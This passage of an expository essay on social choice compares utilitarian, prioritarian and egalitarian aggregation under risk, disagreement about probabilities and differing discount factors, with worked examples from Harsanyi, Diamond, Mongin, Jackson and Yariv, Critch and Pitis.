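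The order also affects when a group should make its plans. Suppose Ann and Bob will share four units of a resource tomorrow. A coin toss will determine which of them gets a utility of 3 from each unit, and the other will get 1. If they wait for the toss and then maximise the minimum utility, the favoured person takes one unit and the other takes three, so both have a utility of 3. If they plan today, they can agree that the favoured person will take everything. Each then has an equal chance of 12 or 0, which gives an expected utility of 6. A group that maximises the sum gives everything to the favoured person whether it decides before or after the toss.

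Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it never matters whether the choice is made before or after uncertainty is resolved, a condition he calls linearity. A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that planning early never lowers anyone's expected utility. Myerson showed that concavity, Pareto optimality and a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) together allow only utilitarian or egalitarian rules.

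### Why not simply add?

The main objection to the sum is that it ignores how the total is divided among people. *The Equality Objection*, an introductory text on utilitarianism, compares a population of 1,000 people who each have a well-being of 45 with one in which 500 people have 80 and 500 have 20. The unequal population has the larger total, 50,000 against 45,000, so a utilitarian must prefer it.

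To measure how much a rule penalises this inequality, we can find the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good under the rule as the unequal population. Economists call this level the *equally distributed equivalent*.

| Rule | Equivalent level of the unequal population |
|---|---|
| Sum | 50 |
| Sum of square roots | 45 |
| Sum of logarithms | 40 |
| Minimum | 20 |

Prioritarians use rules like the two in the middle. Someone who adds square roots happens to be indifferent between the two populations, and someone who adds logarithms prefers the equal one.

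Rawls gave absolute priority to the worst-off. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark write in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that he believed utilitarianism violates Kant's maxim that people are ends in themselves and not just means to the social good. In the example, when we move from the equal population to the unequal one, half the people lose 25 each so that the other half can gain 35. Rawls applied maximin to "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than to utility. He judged each person's position by the goods they could expect over a lifetime, so under his principle we average over chances within each life before identifying the worst-off.

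Harsanyi replied that absolute priority would require redistribution extreme enough to risk civil war, and that people acting collectively accept finite trade-offs. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that economists have often used maximin to design income taxes without reaching extreme results, because taxes that discourage well-paid people from working leave less to redistribute. That is a good defence of maximin in tax policy, but it doesn't make the principle itself less extreme.

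Harsanyi answered milder egalitarians that utilities already account for diminishing returns. A sum of utilities therefore favours sharing money more equally, and penalising inequality in utility as well would count the same fact twice. *Total utilitarianism is fine* makes this argument with a good worth 1 unit of utility per kilogram to Alice and 2 to Bob. The sum is largest when Bob gets everything. The post argues that this seems unfair only because we imagine real people, for whom each extra kilogram is worth less than the last, so the utility functions we wrote down don't describe them.

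Correcting the functions does make the result less extreme. Suppose a kilograms give Alice a utility of √a and b kilograms give Bob 2√b. Maximising the sum then divides 10 kilograms into 2 for Alice and 8 for Bob, which gives them utilities of 1.4 and 5.7. An equal split would give them 2.2 and 4.5. So even after we allow for diminishing returns, maximising the sum moves resources from the person who is worse off under an equal split to the person who is better off. Prioritarians object to this transfer, so they aren't counting diminishing returns twice.

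They still have to choose an order. If we add the square roots of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, the coin toss scores about 4.5, which is higher than the score of 4 for giving them 4 each. If we take the square roots first and then average over the coin toss, it scores only about 3.2, so 4 each ranks higher.

Violating Pareto can leave each person only slightly worse off in expectation. In an example from Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), one coin toss gives 81 to one person and 9 to the other, and another toss gives them 64 and 25. Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. The sum of square roots is 12 under the first toss and 13 under the second, however the coins land, so an ex post prioritarian picks the second. Each person then expects half a unit less, but the gap between them falls from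 72 to 39. Mongin and Pivato also report an argument by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico that ex post rules typically lead to more spending on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Such events expose everyone to a small risk but harm a few people very badly, so they create little inequality in people's expectations, which are what an ex ante rule compares.

### Tossing a coin for an indivisible good

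*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) makes the best-known objection to applying the vNM axioms to society. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, which would give either Ann or Bob a utility of 1, and they have equal claims to it. It can give the good to Ann or toss a coin for it. The expected sum of utilities is 1 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake", and concluded that social preferences need not maximise expected utility.

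Mongin and Pivato explain that his example is a problem for many egalitarians too. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally valuable, every result of the toss is as valuable as giving the good to Ann. Any rule that treats the two people alike and respects dominance must therefore be indifferent between the toss and giving the good to Ann. This includes the ex post minimum, which is 0 either way. The ex ante minimum favours the toss, since it is ½ with the toss and 0 without it.

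Many people share Diamond's view. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. A utilitarian can accept the point about partiality, since officials who are free to choose might choose corruptly. But nobody is corrupt in Diamond's example, so only the argument from equal footing applies.

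Harsanyi replied that society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a natural lottery had already taken place. Before birth, so to speak, Ann and Bob had equal chances of being the lucky one, and he saw no reason why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than a biological one. If artificial lotteries had moral value, he suggested, we should want to reassign people's genes at random through genetic engineering, which hardly anyone thinks would be an improvement.

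This reply relies on Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. She has a 50 per cent chance of getting the good whether or not anyone tosses a coin. Simon Grant and three co-authors published a response in 2010, which Mongin and Pivato describe. If the good simply goes to Ann, the observer is uncertain only about who she is. A toss gives her a chance of getting the good whoever she turns out to be. Grant and his co-authors allow her to prefer uncertainty about what will happen to her over uncertainty about who she will be. The resulting rule adds up concave functions of people's expected utilities, and it favours the toss.

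Other critics, including Broome and Myerson, have asked why the government should stop after one toss. If Ann wins, giving her the good is again worse than tossing a coin, so it seems the government should toss again, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the situation has changed, because Bob has had his chance. They give up the independence axiom and adopt two other conditions. The first conflicts with the axiom. It requires that if society is indifferent between two lotteries but some people prefer one and some the other, an even chance of the two is better than either. The second is weaker than the axiom. It requires a ⅓–⅔ mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as a ⅔–⅓ mixture, and likewise for other odds. Together with continuity and strong Pareto, these conditions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

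One such rule for two people multiplies their expected utilities. The product equals the square of the mean minus the variance. In Diamond's example, the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving the good to Ann scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Epstein and Segal use another example to show how such a rule can avoid endless tossing. Suppose Ann and Bob need a treatment that only one of them can have, worth 10 to either. There are also two units of money to share. Getting one unit is worth 2 to either person, and getting both is worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an equal chance of 12 and 2 and expects 7, so the product is 49. If Ann wins and the government applies the product afresh, it will give both units to Bob, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But if Ann and Bob had known that the loser would always get all the money, each would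 have expected only 6.5.

To stick to its plan, the government must keep counting what would have happened if Bob had won. If it gives each person one unit of money, the product over the whole plan is still 7 × 7 = 49. If it breaks the plan only now that Ann has won, Ann's average over both outcomes of the coin toss is 6 and Bob's is 7.5, so the product falls to 45. The same reasoning rules out a second toss for the treatment.

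This answers the objection, but it makes the right decision today depend on lotteries that are already over, including outcomes that didn't happen. The theory also doesn't determine how far back to count those lotteries. If we start before birth, nature's lottery may already have given Bob his fair chance, as Harsanyi thought, but if we start when the good arrives, he hasn't had one yet. The rule also violates dominance, because it ranks the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) above giving each person 4, by 25 to 16, although both results of the toss score 0.

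Broome proposed a way to agree with Diamond and keep the vNM axioms. If it is better for Bob to lose a fair toss than to be passed over, these are two different outcomes for him, and his utilities should reflect the difference. Suppose that having had a fair chance is worth 0.2 to the loser. The toss then gives a total of 1.2 however the coin lands, while giving the good to Ann without a toss gives 1, so the toss has the higher total.

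We can excuse any violation of an axiom by describing the outcomes more finely, so the axioms rule nothing out unless something limits the descriptions. The vNM axioms also require us to rank impossible lotteries, such as one in which Bob is certain to lose a fair toss. Fleurbaey accepts that having had a chance can count as part of a person's own good, but thinks it would be better to model the value of fair lotteries explicitly.

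### Keeping dominance and part of Pareto

Fleurbaey also asks how much of the Pareto principle an egalitarian can keep without violating dominance. He requires society to follow unanimous preferences when there is no risk, and also when everyone is sure to end up equally well off, even if how well off is uncertain. In the second case the population is like one person taking a gamble, and he sees no egalitarian reason to overrule the unanimous preference.

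These conditions determine the rule almost completely. If we replace each possible result of a gamble with its equally distributed equivalent, dominance implies that the gamble's value stays the same. Everyone now faces the same gamble with equal results, so society must judge it by its expected utility. Society must therefore rank options by their *expected equally distributed equivalent*.

Fleurbaey's rule differs from averaging sums of square roots. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have 4.5 each for certain or toss a coin that gives them both 9 or both 1. They both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 5. The average sum of square roots is 4 for the toss and about 4.2 for the sure thing, so that rule ranks the sure thing higher, even though the toss can't create inequality. Under Fleurbaey's rule, the two outcomes of the toss are equivalent to 9 each and 1 each, so the toss is worth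 5 and ranks higher. But his rule can still go against both people's preferences when a toss is certain to produce inequality. With square roots, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are each equivalent to 2.5 for both people, so the rule ranks 4 each above a toss between them, although the toss gives each person an expected 5.

Fleurbaey's rule has its own drawbacks. It ranks the two options in Diamond's example equally, and it often prevents us from evaluating a decision by looking only at the people it affects. Suppose a decision affects only Ann, who can have a utility of 4.5 for certain or an equal chance of 9 and 1. Bob died long ago. If his lifetime utility was 0, the rule (again with square roots) gives 1.25 for the gamble and about 1.13 for the sure thing, so Ann should gamble. If it was 100, the values are 36.25 and about 36.7, so she should not. It is hard to see why Bob's life should affect whether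 Ann takes this risk.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2012), in *Equally-distributed equivalent utility, ex post egalitarianism and utilitarianism*, derive the same family of rules from the preferences of Harsanyi's observer. They also compare it with the 2010 family, which adds up functions of people's expected utilities and can favour Diamond's toss. If the range of possible options is rich enough, only utilitarian rules belong to both families.

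Some economists combine the two orders, giving weight λ to a rule's ex ante score and 1 − λ to its ex post score. When the score is the minimum utility, this gives plausible results in Diamond's example. The toss scores ½λ, giving the good to Ann scores 0, and an arrangement that guaranteed each person a utility of ½ would be best, with a score of ½. Fleurbaey objects that a mixture combines the drawbacks of both approaches. In the choice between 4 each and the toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), 4 each scores 4 and the toss scores 5λ. The toss therefore ranks higher if λ is above 0.8, which violates dominance, and 4 each ranks higher if λ is below 0.8, which violates ex ante Pareto.

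### When decisions repeat

A controller that makes the same kind of decision every day also has to add up results over time. Hall and colleagues describe three operations, which are summing over time, averaging over chance, and combining people's results by some rule. Swapping the sum and the average when they are next to each other doesn't change the result, so the six possible orders give only four different criteria. If the rule for combining people is also a sum, all four are the same.

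They illustrate the differences with a task that two agents must do twice. Each time, one agent can do it alone at a cost of 10, or both can share it at a cost of 8 each. The rule is to minimise the largest cost to any one agent. The table gives each plan's score, where lower is better.

| What the rule is applied to | Share both times | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss once for who goes first |
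|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected total costs | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual total costs | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

A designer who applies the rule to expected costs at each stage will accept tossing a coin each time, although there is an even chance that the same agent does the task twice. If the designer applies the rule to actual total costs, the coin tosses score 15, the average of 20 and 10, and the designer prefers plans in which the agents are certain to take turns. If the designer applies it to actual costs at each stage, the best plan is to share the task both times. This costs each agent 16 in total, whereas taking turns would cost each of them 10. Insisting on equality at every stage can therefore make everyone worse off, even without any uncertainty. Adding up the agents' costs avoids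 this mistake, but it ranks taking turns as no better than making one agent do the task both times.

Hall and colleagues then simulated a bus operator with 13 buses. Six normally serve a city and three a suburb, and the other four are spares to allocate each day. Demand in the suburb is constant, but in the city it switches at random between moderate and high. Each working bus has a 2 per cent chance of needing a day's maintenance after serving the city and a 1 per cent chance after serving the suburb. The benefit to each zone is the total waiting time that the extra buses save its travellers. One extra bus reduces the average wait from 5 minutes to about 4.3 in the city and from 10 minutes to 7.5 in the suburb, so it saves more total time in the city only if the city has over 3.5 times as many travellers as the suburb.

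The simulation covered seven days and ran 1,000 times. When the operator maximised the sum, the city got more of the spare buses. When it maximised the smaller of the two zones' benefits, the gap narrowed under all four criteria, but in different ways:

| What the rule is applied to | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected benefits, each day or over the week | Nearly equal benefits in a typical week, but a large gap in a week when city demand was high every day |
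| Actual benefits each day | Equality every day, but lower weekly benefits for both zones than under the other criteria |
| Actual benefits over the week | A much smaller gap at the end of both kinds of week |

Under the two expected criteria, the operator sent more buses to the city on busy days and planned to compensate the suburb on quieter ones. In a week without quieter days, the suburb was never compensated. When the operator instead applied the rule to each day's actual benefits, it sent more buses to the suburb on busy days, because each city bus helped more people on those days and the suburb needed more buses to keep up.

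The operator that equalised actual weekly benefits did better because it kept a running total for each zone and corrected gaps as they arose. The other three criteria require only the current situation and the date. As with Epstein and Segal's rule, fairness over time depends on keeping a record, and someone has to decide how long it should last. Hall and colleagues suggest that an allocation from ten years ago perhaps should not affect today's.

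Compensation can also fail because the controller keeps replanning. Many energy systems use *model predictive control*, in which the controller plans several hours ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. In a simulation of households with batteries, Hall and colleagues found that a plan to minimise the largest total cost gave one household no energy from the grid in the first few steps and made up for it later. If every new plan postpones the compensation, that household may never get any energy.

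They also simulated a six-hour reduction in the capacity of the power line to three households. The maximin plan spread the cost across all the households. But after the controller had replanned repeatedly, the worst-affected household bore a larger cost than it did when the controller minimised the sum, and the total cost was 13 per cent higher.

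## When people disagree about probabilities or discount the future differently

So far, everyone in a group has used the same probabilities. When Ann and Bob each expected 5 from a coin toss, both believed the coin was fair. Harsanyi's theorem assumes this agreement, but people who have to decide together often disagree about probabilities.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Each man's utility is 1 if he wins, 0 if they don't fight, and −5 if he loses and dies. Each is 85 per cent sure he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. Both prefer the duel, and ex ante Pareto requires society to prefer it too. But one will win and the other will die, so their utilities will sum to −4 whoever wins.

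Both men want to fight only because their beliefs conflict. If p is the probability that the first man wins, fighting is worthwhile for him when p is above 5/6 and for his opponent when p is below 1/6, so no single value of p would make them both want to fight.

### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls agreement *spurious unanimity* when people rank two options the same way for opposite reasons. He imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and end a way of life they dislike. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason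 to pay for it. He doesn't conclude that the organisation should refuse, since the people's opposing reasons don't settle the question.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that trade based on different tastes is desirable because tastes can't be wrong, but that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. This is their answer to the objection that adults are free to bet against each other and that we normally welcome voluntary trade.

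Even a small disagreement about probabilities can produce spurious unanimity. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and Bob thinks 55 per cent. They also toss three fair coins, which all land heads with probability 1/8. Ann gives "it rains and the coins don't all land heads" a probability of 52.5 per cent, and Bob gives it 48.1 per cent. If Ann prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x, both prefer getting x if this event happens and y if it doesn't over the reverse, because each thinks this makes their own favourite more likely.

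### Why no group belief fits

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that ex ante Pareto leads to dictatorship when both beliefs and tastes vary enough. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the simplest version, with two people. Suppose Ann and Bob assign different probabilities, and their utilities differ in more than unit, zero or sign. If the group has its own probabilities and utilities, maximises expected utility and satisfies ex ante Pareto, then its probabilities and utilities must both be Ann's or both be Bob's. Under strong Pareto, which also requires the group to side with one person when the other is indifferent, dictatorship fails too, so no solution exists. With more people, the same results hold if nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', and likewise for utilities.

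We can see why by applying Harsanyi's algebra to plans that depend on the weather. Suppose Ann now thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent and Bob thinks it is 20 per cent. Ex ante Pareto implies that the group scores a plan by

a × (Ann's expected utility) + b × (Bob's expected utility),

apart from a constant, where each person's expected utility uses that person's own probabilities. What Ann gets if it rains therefore has a weight of 0.8a, and what Bob gets has a weight of 0.2b. If it stays dry, the weights are 0.2a and 0.8b. With a and b equal, one unit for Ann is worth four units for Bob in the rain and a quarter of a unit in dry weather.

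But a group with a single utility function must trade Ann's utility against Bob's at the same rate whatever the weather. The rates can match only if a or b is zero, which makes Bob or Ann a dictator. If the two had the same tastes, the group would not need to trade one's utility against the other's, and it could use a mixture of their beliefs.

Peitler and Schlag classify the solutions by whether they weaken the Pareto condition or the requirements on the group's preferences.

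### Pareto only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues still assume that the group maximises expected utility, but they restrict Pareto indifference to options whose results have undisputed probabilities. If everyone is indifferent between two options and agrees on how likely each result is, the group must be indifferent too. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who is likely to win.

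People share probabilities on these options, so Harsanyi's theorem makes the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities. More surprisingly, the group's probabilities must also be a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of 1/2. Then everyone is indifferent between getting x if it happens and y otherwise, and getting y if it happens and x otherwise, so the group must be indifferent too. If the group prefers x to y, it can be indifferent only if it also gives the event a probability of 1/2. Starting from this fact, Gilboa and colleagues show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the individual probabilities.

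If the group gives the duellists' beliefs equal weight, it gives each man a 50 per cent chance of winning. At those odds each man's expected utility is ½ × 1 − ½ × 5 = −2, so the group opposes the duel whatever positive weights it puts on their utilities. The drawback of this approach is that the group has to overrule two men who both favour the duel. The theorem also does not fix the weights on beliefs or on utilities. The two sets can differ, so a group could take its beliefs from experts and its values from everybody, and dictatorship is still possible unless further conditions exclude it.

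A less obvious problem is that people may agree about a probability because each is missing what the other knows. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which, say, 5 per cent of the balls are white and the rest are black. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. We ask them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. If Ann drew a white ball, the number is even only if Bob drew one too, so she says 5 per cent. Suppose Bob also says 5 per cent. Anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even, but averaging the answers gives 5 per cent.

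Mongin and Pivato call this "complementary ignorance". *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses their term and points out that the restricted condition requires society to follow such agreements. In the urn example, Ann and Bob could avoid the mistake by telling each other their answers, since each would then realise that the other had drawn a white ball. A group that wants to rely on shared probabilities should therefore let its members exchange information first.

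*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds another difficulty when people's beliefs are too vague for a single probability. Even if everyone has the same set of possible probabilities, respecting people's tastes is incompatible with Pareto*, the condition that the group must not consider one option at least as good as another unless some member does.

### Averaging beliefs and adding normalised utilities

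Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, sets both sets of weights by giving everyone's beliefs equal weight and adding utilities on the 0–1 scale of relative utilitarianism. Each duellist's utility is then 0 for losing, 1 for winning and 5/6 for not fighting. The total is 1.67 without the duel and 1 with it.

The main new axiom applies when a person joins a group that is indifferent between two options. If the newcomer and the group assign the same probabilities to the results of each option, the group must adopt the newcomer's preference between the two. Brandl shows that the rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom and five others. One of the five is a version of Dhillon and Mertens's condition about redundant options. The other four require that a group of one have its member's preferences, that nobody can impose their beliefs on a group, that small changes in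 preferences have small effects, and that everyone be treated alike.

In Brandl's example, two experts, Ann and Bill, advise on a risky option and a safe one. The risky option leads to result a in one state of the world and b in the other, while the safe option always leads to c.

| | Probability of the first state | Utility of a, b and c | Risky option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
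| Bill | 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Group | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The group chooses the safe option, although Bill prefers the risky one and Ann is indifferent. If Ann's utility for c were 0.89, both experts would prefer the risky option, and the group would still reject it by 1.69 to 1. This seems right, because Ann likes the risky option only if a is likely and Bill only if b is likely, while both are nearly satisfied with c.

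The rule has the drawbacks of the 0–1 scale, on which a very bad option that nobody would choose can change the weights. It also gives a careless guess as much influence as a careful forecast. That is hard to defend when some members know more than others, because fairness between people doesn't require treating their evidence as equally good.

### Letting weights follow predictions

Andrew Critch, who studies how people with different beliefs could share control of an AI system, keeps ex ante Pareto in full and gives up the single group belief. The system maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated with that owner's own probabilities. If wᵢ is person i's weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave to an observation o, then after observing o the system must maximise

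Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(o) Eᵢ[uᵢ | o],

where Eᵢ[uᵢ | o] is person i's expected utility given o. The system therefore multiplies each person's weight by the probability that the person gave to what actually happened.

If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, her weight becomes four times his. If they make the same forecasts for the next two days and it rains on both, the ratio rises to 64 to 1. Each accepts this arrangement in advance because each expects their own weight to increase.

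Mongin's theorem rules out these same changing rates for a group with one utility function. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if the group's utility for a result may depend on the state of the world, but then the group's preferences no longer determine its probabilities. We could say that Ann's interests matter more to the group when it rains, or that the group's probabilities are different, and either description would fit every choice the group makes.

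Averaging beliefs also rewards good forecasts, but only with more influence over what the group believes. Suppose Ann expects rain each day with probability 80 per cent, independently of other days, and Bob does the same with probability 20 per cent. Their average for the first day is 50 per cent. If it rains and the group updates by Bayes' rule, the weight on Ann's forecast rises from one half to four fifths, and the group expects rain the next day with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Bob's welfare still counts as much as before, whereas under Critch's rule it would count for less because he gave rain a lower probability than Ann did.

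Critch's rule also approves the duel, even if the system knows that the two men are equally good shots, because their own expectations add up to 0.20. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, makes a similar objection to the version that Critch developed with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell. When the system has better information than the people it serves, the result is worse for them than it could be, so Pitis recommends trying to unify their probabilities. The rule has the fault that Mongin found in spurious unanimity if it is taken as an account of what is good for people. It makes more sense as a contract between people who trust only their own judgment and would otherwise refuse to share the system.

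### Patience and impatience

Differences in patience cause the same trouble as differences in belief. A *discount factor* of 0.9 means that utility counts 0.9 times as much if it comes one period later, 0.81 times as much if it comes two periods later, and so on. Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.9 and Bob has 0.5, and they must choose between a utility of 1 for each of them at some date and 1.3 for each of them one period after that. Ann always prefers to wait, because 1.3 × 0.9 is more than 1. Bob never does, because 1.3 × 0.5 is less than 1. Neither ever changes their mind, but a group that adds up their discounted utilities does:

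| Periods until the choice | Total for taking 1 | Total for waiting for 1.3 | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.3 |

Five periods ahead, the group plans to wait, but when the time comes, it takes the 1. The plan mostly reflects Ann's wishes, because Bob hardly cares about anything that far away. When the time comes to choose, Bob cares about the present as much as Ann does, and his preference for not waiting is stronger than her preference for waiting.

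Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted sum of this kind has a *present bias*, meaning that the group is more impatient about immediate choices than about distant ones, if at least two people with positive weights have different discount factors and everyone gets the same utility from the same consumption. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward t periods away counts 1/(1 + t) times as much as an immediate one. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists have used to explain why individuals put off saving or exercise. An economist who studied only the group's choices might therefore wrongly conclude that its members were inconsistent.

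Giving the group its own discount factor, such as the average of 0.7, doesn't help. Suppose a change to the plan gives each person 4.7 more units of utility now, 14 fewer next period and 10 more the period after.

- For Ann, the change is worth 4.7 − 0.9 × 14 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.2.
- For Bob, it is worth 4.7 − 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 0.2.
- For a group with a factor of 0.7, it is worth 4.7 − 0.7 × 14 + 0.49 × 10 = −0.2.

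Both people want the change, but the group rejects it. Bob likes it mainly because it gives him more now, and Ann because it gives her more at the end. Jackson and Yariv use changes of this kind to prove a general theorem about people who share a single stream of consumption. Suppose the group's utility function is smooth and follows unanimous preferences. Suppose also that its ranking of two streams stays the same when both are postponed equally, and doesn't depend on periods in which they are identical. Then the group must use one member's discount factor, and if everyone's factor is different, that member is a dictator.

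Jackson and Yariv compare their theorem with Mongin's because periods in theirs correspond to states of the world in his, and discount factors to probabilities. If everyone has the same discount factor, the group can add up even very different utilities without contradicting itself.

Voting leads to a different problem. Jackson and Yariv show that if no majority shares the same discount factor, majority voting over unrestricted streams of consumption violates transitivity. The median voter decides when preferences are single-peaked along a line. But streams can differ in how much they offer now, how much they offer overall and how they spread it over time, so they can't be ordered along a single line, and the person with the median discount factor may not decide the outcome.

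### Planners in the laboratory

To see how people combine other people's time preferences, Jackson and Yariv asked 60 participants at a laboratory in Los Angeles to make 38 choices, each of which determined payments to a group of three. In one choice, the underlying options were 105 tokens now or 160 tokens a period later, for two members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. The third member got 80 either way. Participants saw only the discounted payments, which add up as follows:

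| | Earlier option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice now | 105 + 105 + 80 = 290 | 32 + 144 + 80 = 256 |
| Same choice, one period later | 21 + 95 + 80 = 196 | 6 + 130 + 80 = 216 |

Someone who maximises the sum picks the earlier option in the first row and the later option in the second, as more than a third of the participants did. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports that, across all such pairs, three quarters of the participants were present-biased and one person (fewer than 2 per cent) was consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the sum, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

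Nobody in the experiment had to wait for a payment, and the discount factors were assigned, so the participants' own impatience can't explain the result. It is good evidence that adding up other people's interests is enough to produce present bias, but we can't infer from it how real committees treat the future.

### Weights that depend on the past

A group can keep to its plans if it stops giving everyone equal weight at each new date. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's result conflates two requirements. *Time consistency* means the group still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out. *Time invariance* means it judges the future the same way at every date. A group that gives up time invariance can be consistent without a dictator.

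In the example, the group can carry forward Ann's and Bob's weights from the original plan. After five periods these are 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for Ann and 0.5⁵ = 0.03 for Bob. With these weights, waiting still scores 0.71 and taking the 1 still scores 0.62, so the group waits.

Pitis reaches the same solution for reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Designers usually make the reward *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference, and that its preferences between plans never change merely because time has passed. If the agent's objectives can have different discount factors, no Markovian combination of their rewards meets these conditions.

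Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted rewards gives these totals:

| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

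To prevent this, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works. This makes the reward for playing depend on how many days have passed, but the agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

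Discount factors change these weights as probabilities do under Critch's rule, and one side again ends up with almost all the influence. After ten days, the weight of work relative to play has grown by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. This is harmless if both objectives belong to one person who wants to stop procrastinating. If they belong to two people, the impatient one loses nearly all say over the future, including days that will matter a great deal to that person when they arrive. Pitis also objects that perfect consistency makes later generations carry out the preferences of the first.

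Pitis proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", which mixes some of the original weights back in at each step. A parameter η sets how much of the past to keep, from 0 (start afresh every day) to 1 (never depart from the first plan). Pitis tests it on an agent whose taste for constant play gradually changes into a taste for playing once every ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, the results are worth 2.635 when η is 0 and 3.200 when η is 1. When η is 0.98, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.198. The difference from 3.200 is small because even a discount factor of 0.9 makes anything after 50 days count for very little.

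## Whether agents pursuing their own objectives maximise the sum

All the rules so far assume that somebody chooses one option for the whole group, but often each member chooses separately. Drivers pick their own roads, and each component of a large system may follow its own instructions. The group may then never reach the maximum sum of utilities, even if every member does as well as possible given what the others do.

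In one case there is no problem. If each agent's score sᵢ depends only on its own action aᵢ, then

max [s₁(a₁) + … + sₙ(aₙ)] = max s₁(a₁) + … + max sₙ(aₙ),

so agents who maximise their own scores also maximise the sum. Edgeworth's engines are like this if each has its own supply of fuel. But the equation can fail when one agent's action affects another's score.

### Two roads

Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns by either of two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. As long as anyone is on the first road, the second is faster, so drivers keep switching until they are all on the second road and the journey takes everyone an hour. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

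A planner who sends a fraction x of the drivers along the second road gets an average time of

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x,

which is smallest when x is 1/2. The average is then 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still take an hour and the others take half an hour, so nobody is worse off than in the equilibrium. But the plan doesn't survive if drivers can choose, because anyone on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching.

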